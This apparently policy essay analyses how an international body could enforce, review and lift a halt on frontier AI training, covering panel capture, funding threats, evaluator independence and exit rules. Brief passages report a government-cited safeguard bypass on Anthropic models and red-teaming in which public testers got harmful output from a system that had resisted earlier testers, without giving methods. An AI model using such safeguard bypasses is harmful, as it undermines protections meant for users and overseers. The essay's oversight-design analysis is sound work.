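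Keeping fact-finders separate from decision-makers worked at the IAEA in 2003 and again in 2025, when the secretariat reported findings that were unwelcome to a powerful member or a majority on the Board. But separation helps only if the fact-finders are free to investigate. Under the draft, either power can block a challenge inspection, so the people who decide on penalties could also keep violations from being found. The technical staff would need the right to start inspections themselves, which the draft's two powers have good reasons to refuse.

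An episode in June 2026 shows the difficulty of leaving every role to one authority. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026), the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding, and Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages by 1 July, after the company had trained a filter that blocked the bypass. Outsiders had little evidence to judge either the stop or the restart by.

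Separating fact-finding from decision-making makes it easier to shift blame. Decision-makers can say the evidence was unclear, and fact-finders can say nobody asked them the right question. A charter could set the question in advance and require the council to answer each finding in writing by a deadline, but a council that wants to delay will still find reasons to do so.

### Scheduled review

Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, must reassess its limits at least every four years using reports from expert panels, and they have tightened the limits repeatedly. But when review dates are fixed, everyone knows when to lobby. In reviews of CORSIA, the carbon offsetting scheme for international aviation, airlines have pushed for a weaker baseline and campaigners for a stronger one.

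The draft halt agreement has a review conference every three years, and Scher and colleagues think the interval may need to be shorter. They cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. If the ban on research failed and gains continued at that rate, a permitted training run three years from now could do what takes 27 times as much computation today.

A review should also cover who sits on the council. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) points out that institutions rarely adapt at once to changes in power. Germany and Japan still have no permanent seats on the UN Security Council because of a decision from 1944–45. A two-member AI council could go out of date much faster, since Scher and colleagues think the next country might be only a couple of years behind the two members. But the members would have to vote to dilute their own power,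 and a review conference cannot make them do that.

### The rule for ending the halt

There is no good model for deciding when to lift a halt. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully specifies when operation may resume. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear weapons, missile defense, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mainly cover states that want to leave early.

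Much therefore depends on what happens if the parties disagree about ending the halt. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has no end date, so either the United States or China could keep the halt going against the other's wishes. Finke would have the agreement end after five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt for another two years or let it end, so a single power could probably end it.

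The UN's sanctions on Iraq show the danger of a restriction that lasts until everyone agrees to end it. After the 1991 war, lifting the sanctions required a new decision by the Security Council, which the United States or Britain could veto. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, but the sanctions lasted until May 2003, after the invasion. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors, which made it much harder to judge whether the sanctions should be lifted. From 2000, the Council put time limits on many of its new sanctions, so that continuing them would require a new vote.

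Members can extend an agreement that has a time limit. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. In early 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START for five years, two days before it was due to expire. But Finke warns that if an AI halt had a fixed end date, companies that expected it to lapse could spend the last year preparing to expand, and everyone with an interest in the result would know when to press governments.

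Tying the end of the halt to evidence that AI had become safe to develop would be better than setting a date, but evidence is easier to game. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. In a public challenge on the same system, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a halt body that had accepted the earlier test as proof of safety would have been wrong.

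People could also try to prevent the conditions for lifting the halt from being met. If lifting it required a long period without AI accidents, somebody who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident. If it required a joint global AI project that included a certain state, that state could keep the halt in force by staying out. A company with the best existing models might also want the halt to continue because nobody could train better ones, much as businesses in Stigler's theory use regulation to keep out competitors. This is an inference, and most AI companies would probably gain more if the halt ended.

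The body could reduce the harm from a mistake by raising the limit on computation in steps. If each step tripled the permitted computation, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations would take about four steps, with a review after each. Finke also favors gradual increases. The body could only partly reverse an increase, though, because it could lower the limit again but could not recall copies of a model that a company had already released.

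### An example with two panels

Suppose two panels must both approve before the halt body can lift the limit. Someone who wants to resume development captures each panel with probability 0.2, and a captured panel approves even when lifting the limit is unsafe. If the captures are independent, the chance that both panels are captured is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Now suppose that the panels share a funder, who captures both at once with probability 0.1. To keep each panel's total risk at 0.2, the chance of capture by some other route has to be 1/9, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that both panels are in the wrong hands is then:

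0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11

That is nearly three times the figure for independent panels, although neither panel is any weaker on its own.

Honest panels can also be too cautious. If each of the two panels refuses a justified lifting with probability 0.2, independently of the other, the probability that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The table adds other rules under the same assumptions.

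| Approvals needed | Unsafe lifting passes, independent panels | Unsafe lifting passes, shared funder | Justified lifting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 of 2 | 4% | 11% | 36% |
| 2 of 3 | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| 3 of 3 | 1% | 10% | 49% |

If the panels share a funder, adding a third and requiring all three to agree hardly reduces the risk of lifting the halt when it is unsafe, but it blocks about half of the justified decisions to lift it. Funding two panels separately helps much more than adding a third.

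Whether the second panel is worth having depends on how harmful an unsafe lifting is compared with a wrongful refusal. If the panels are independent, the second one lowers the chance of an unsafe lifting by 16 percentage points and raises the chance of a wrongful refusal by the same amount. If safe and unsafe proposals are equally common, it is then worth having whenever an unsafe lifting does more harm than a wrongful refusal. If the panels share a funder, the chance of an unsafe lifting falls by only about 9 points, so an unsafe lifting has to be at least 1.8 times as harmful. MIRI's researchers, who think one lapse could be fatal, would want the second panel in either case. Someone who expected a long halt to collapse, or to drive development into secret laboratories, might not want it.

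Repeated votes change these probabilities. If panels err independently, the chance that three in a row block a justified proposal is under 5 percent. But a panel that refused out of caution will often refuse again for the same reason. Supporters of lifting the halt when it is unsafe can also keep trying. If each of five independent panels has a 4 percent chance of approving their proposal, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent. Requiring new evidence before a rejected proposal could return would reduce that risk, but it would also delay justified proposals that panels had rejected by mistake.

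### If the largest payer stops paying

If the United States stopped paying its half of the budget for the two-member council in the draft, and China kept paying on time, the body would fall short by six months' spending every year. A reserve of three months' spending would run out before the end of the first year, but a reserve of 24 months would last four years, the length of an American presidential term.

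Advance funding protects the body against a payer that is careless or wants to bargain, but it does little against one that wants to leave the agreement. If the United States withdrew its inspectors as well as its money, no medium-sized training run could lawfully begin anywhere, because each needs an American inspector's approval. American laboratories would probably stop reporting, and the body could still pay its staff but could not send them into American data centers.

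A payer may also get what it wants without stopping payment. In the early 1980s the United States provided about a third of the budget of the UN Environment Programme, whose staff were helping to design a program against pollution in the Caribbean. The Reagan administration proposed ending the US contribution but in the end only reduced it. Johnson and Urpelainen report that the staff stayed in the talks with less influence, and that the 1983 convention left out the specific targets they had wanted. A full reserve could help a halt body resist such a threat once the body existed, but not while states were still writing its charter.

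### If a great power demands the head's removal

Under the draft agreement, China could veto a US attempt to remove the body's head, like the one that ousted José Bustani from the OPCW in 2002. But each power can also veto the technical staff's decisions, so the United States could reject everything the head proposed until the head gave up. A single non-renewable term would not prevent this.

A better rule would allow removal only for serious misconduct, after a ruling by an independent tribunal, and would keep the head in office until then. The judgment in Bustani's case came 15 months after he lost his job. ICAO has a similar rule for disputes, under which an appeal to the International Court of Justice suspends the Council's decision. A corrupt head could use the removal rule to stay in office, so the tribunal would need a short deadline, perhaps sixty days.

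The other features would help more indirectly. Removing the head would not erase an awkward finding the head had already published. The great power might still hope for a more compliant successor, or for none, since the draft requires both powers to agree on the appointment. The charter should therefore let a deputy take over at once with full powers. All of this is inference, because nobody has tried this combination of rules against a determined great power.

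### If companies supply all the evaluators

This test is close to current practice. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Perez notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations it had chosen itself.

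Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose its evaluators well but did not give them the employee-level access that its head, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo has a team of six evaluators inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

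A halt body could borrow some of these terms, but a company that picks its evaluators can pick lenient ones. Suppose five evaluators would each approve a doubtful model with probability 0.2, independently. If an outside authority assigns one of them at random, the model passes 20 percent of the time. If the company can keep asking until one approves, the model passes 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). To prevent this, Anthropic has proposed that evaluators be rated and assigned to companies, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The proposal would also require evaluators to have no financial ties to the company they evaluate.

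Rules about individual careers would not cover every tie between evaluators and companies. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, but the reported price shows how much an evaluator's owners might gain from staying on good terms with a company. The AI Evaluator Forum would exclude evaluators that a company owns, governs, or has other significant business with. It also wants funding that continues when evaluators reach unwelcome conclusions.

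The draft by Scher and colleagues has a stronger safeguard, since the United States and China would supply auditors to organizations that pose a high risk. In this stress test, those auditors are missing or also come from the companies. Publication and a separate decision-making body would then help little, because both would depend on the same doubtful evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A halt body would need to employ some evaluators itself and pay them from a common fund. It would still have trouble finding good methods. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. However, a working halt would give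 evaluators time to catch up.

### If the body refuses to end the halt

Suppose alignment researchers have solved the main problems, most independent experts agree, and the body still refuses to lift the halt. It might be sincerely cautious. Its staff might fear for their jobs, or one of the powers on its council might be behind in AI and prefer that nobody advance.

Several of the protections would make this worse, because features that make it hard to pressure the body into lifting a halt also make it hard to pressure it into anything else. Advance funding would keep the body going, limits on outside jobs would give staff a reason to stay, and rules against removal would protect a stubborn head as well as an honest one. The two-panel rule would give each panel a veto.

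If experts assessed the conditions for ending the halt separately from the council and published their findings, everyone could at least see when they considered the conditions met. A scheduled vote on continuing the halt would do more, because the council could no longer prolong it by doing nothing. The majority needed to continue could rise over time, for example from a simple majority of all member states during the first ten years to two thirds after that. The risk is that the halt would lapse during a diplomatic quarrel while it was still necessary. The charter could also reduce the staff's fear of losing their jobs by giving them work after the halt, such as monitoring each stepwise increase in the limit.

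If all that failed, states could bypass the body. During the oil embargo of 1973, France and Britain blocked the OECD, a group of rich countries, from releasing oil from a stockpile. The OECD needed unanimity to act, and also to change that rule. Most of the other members founded the International Energy Agency instead, and the OECD's own staff helped design it.

Leaving a halt agreement would be much more dangerous than leaving an oil committee, because other states could not easily tell whether the group that left was resuming carefully or racing. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make a departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still use force if they had credible evidence that the state was working towards superintelligence. Finke would allow exit in extraordinary circumstances with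 only four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. The stricter terms make it harder to abandon a halt while it is still necessary, but they also give states fewer peaceful ways to withdraw once it no longer is.
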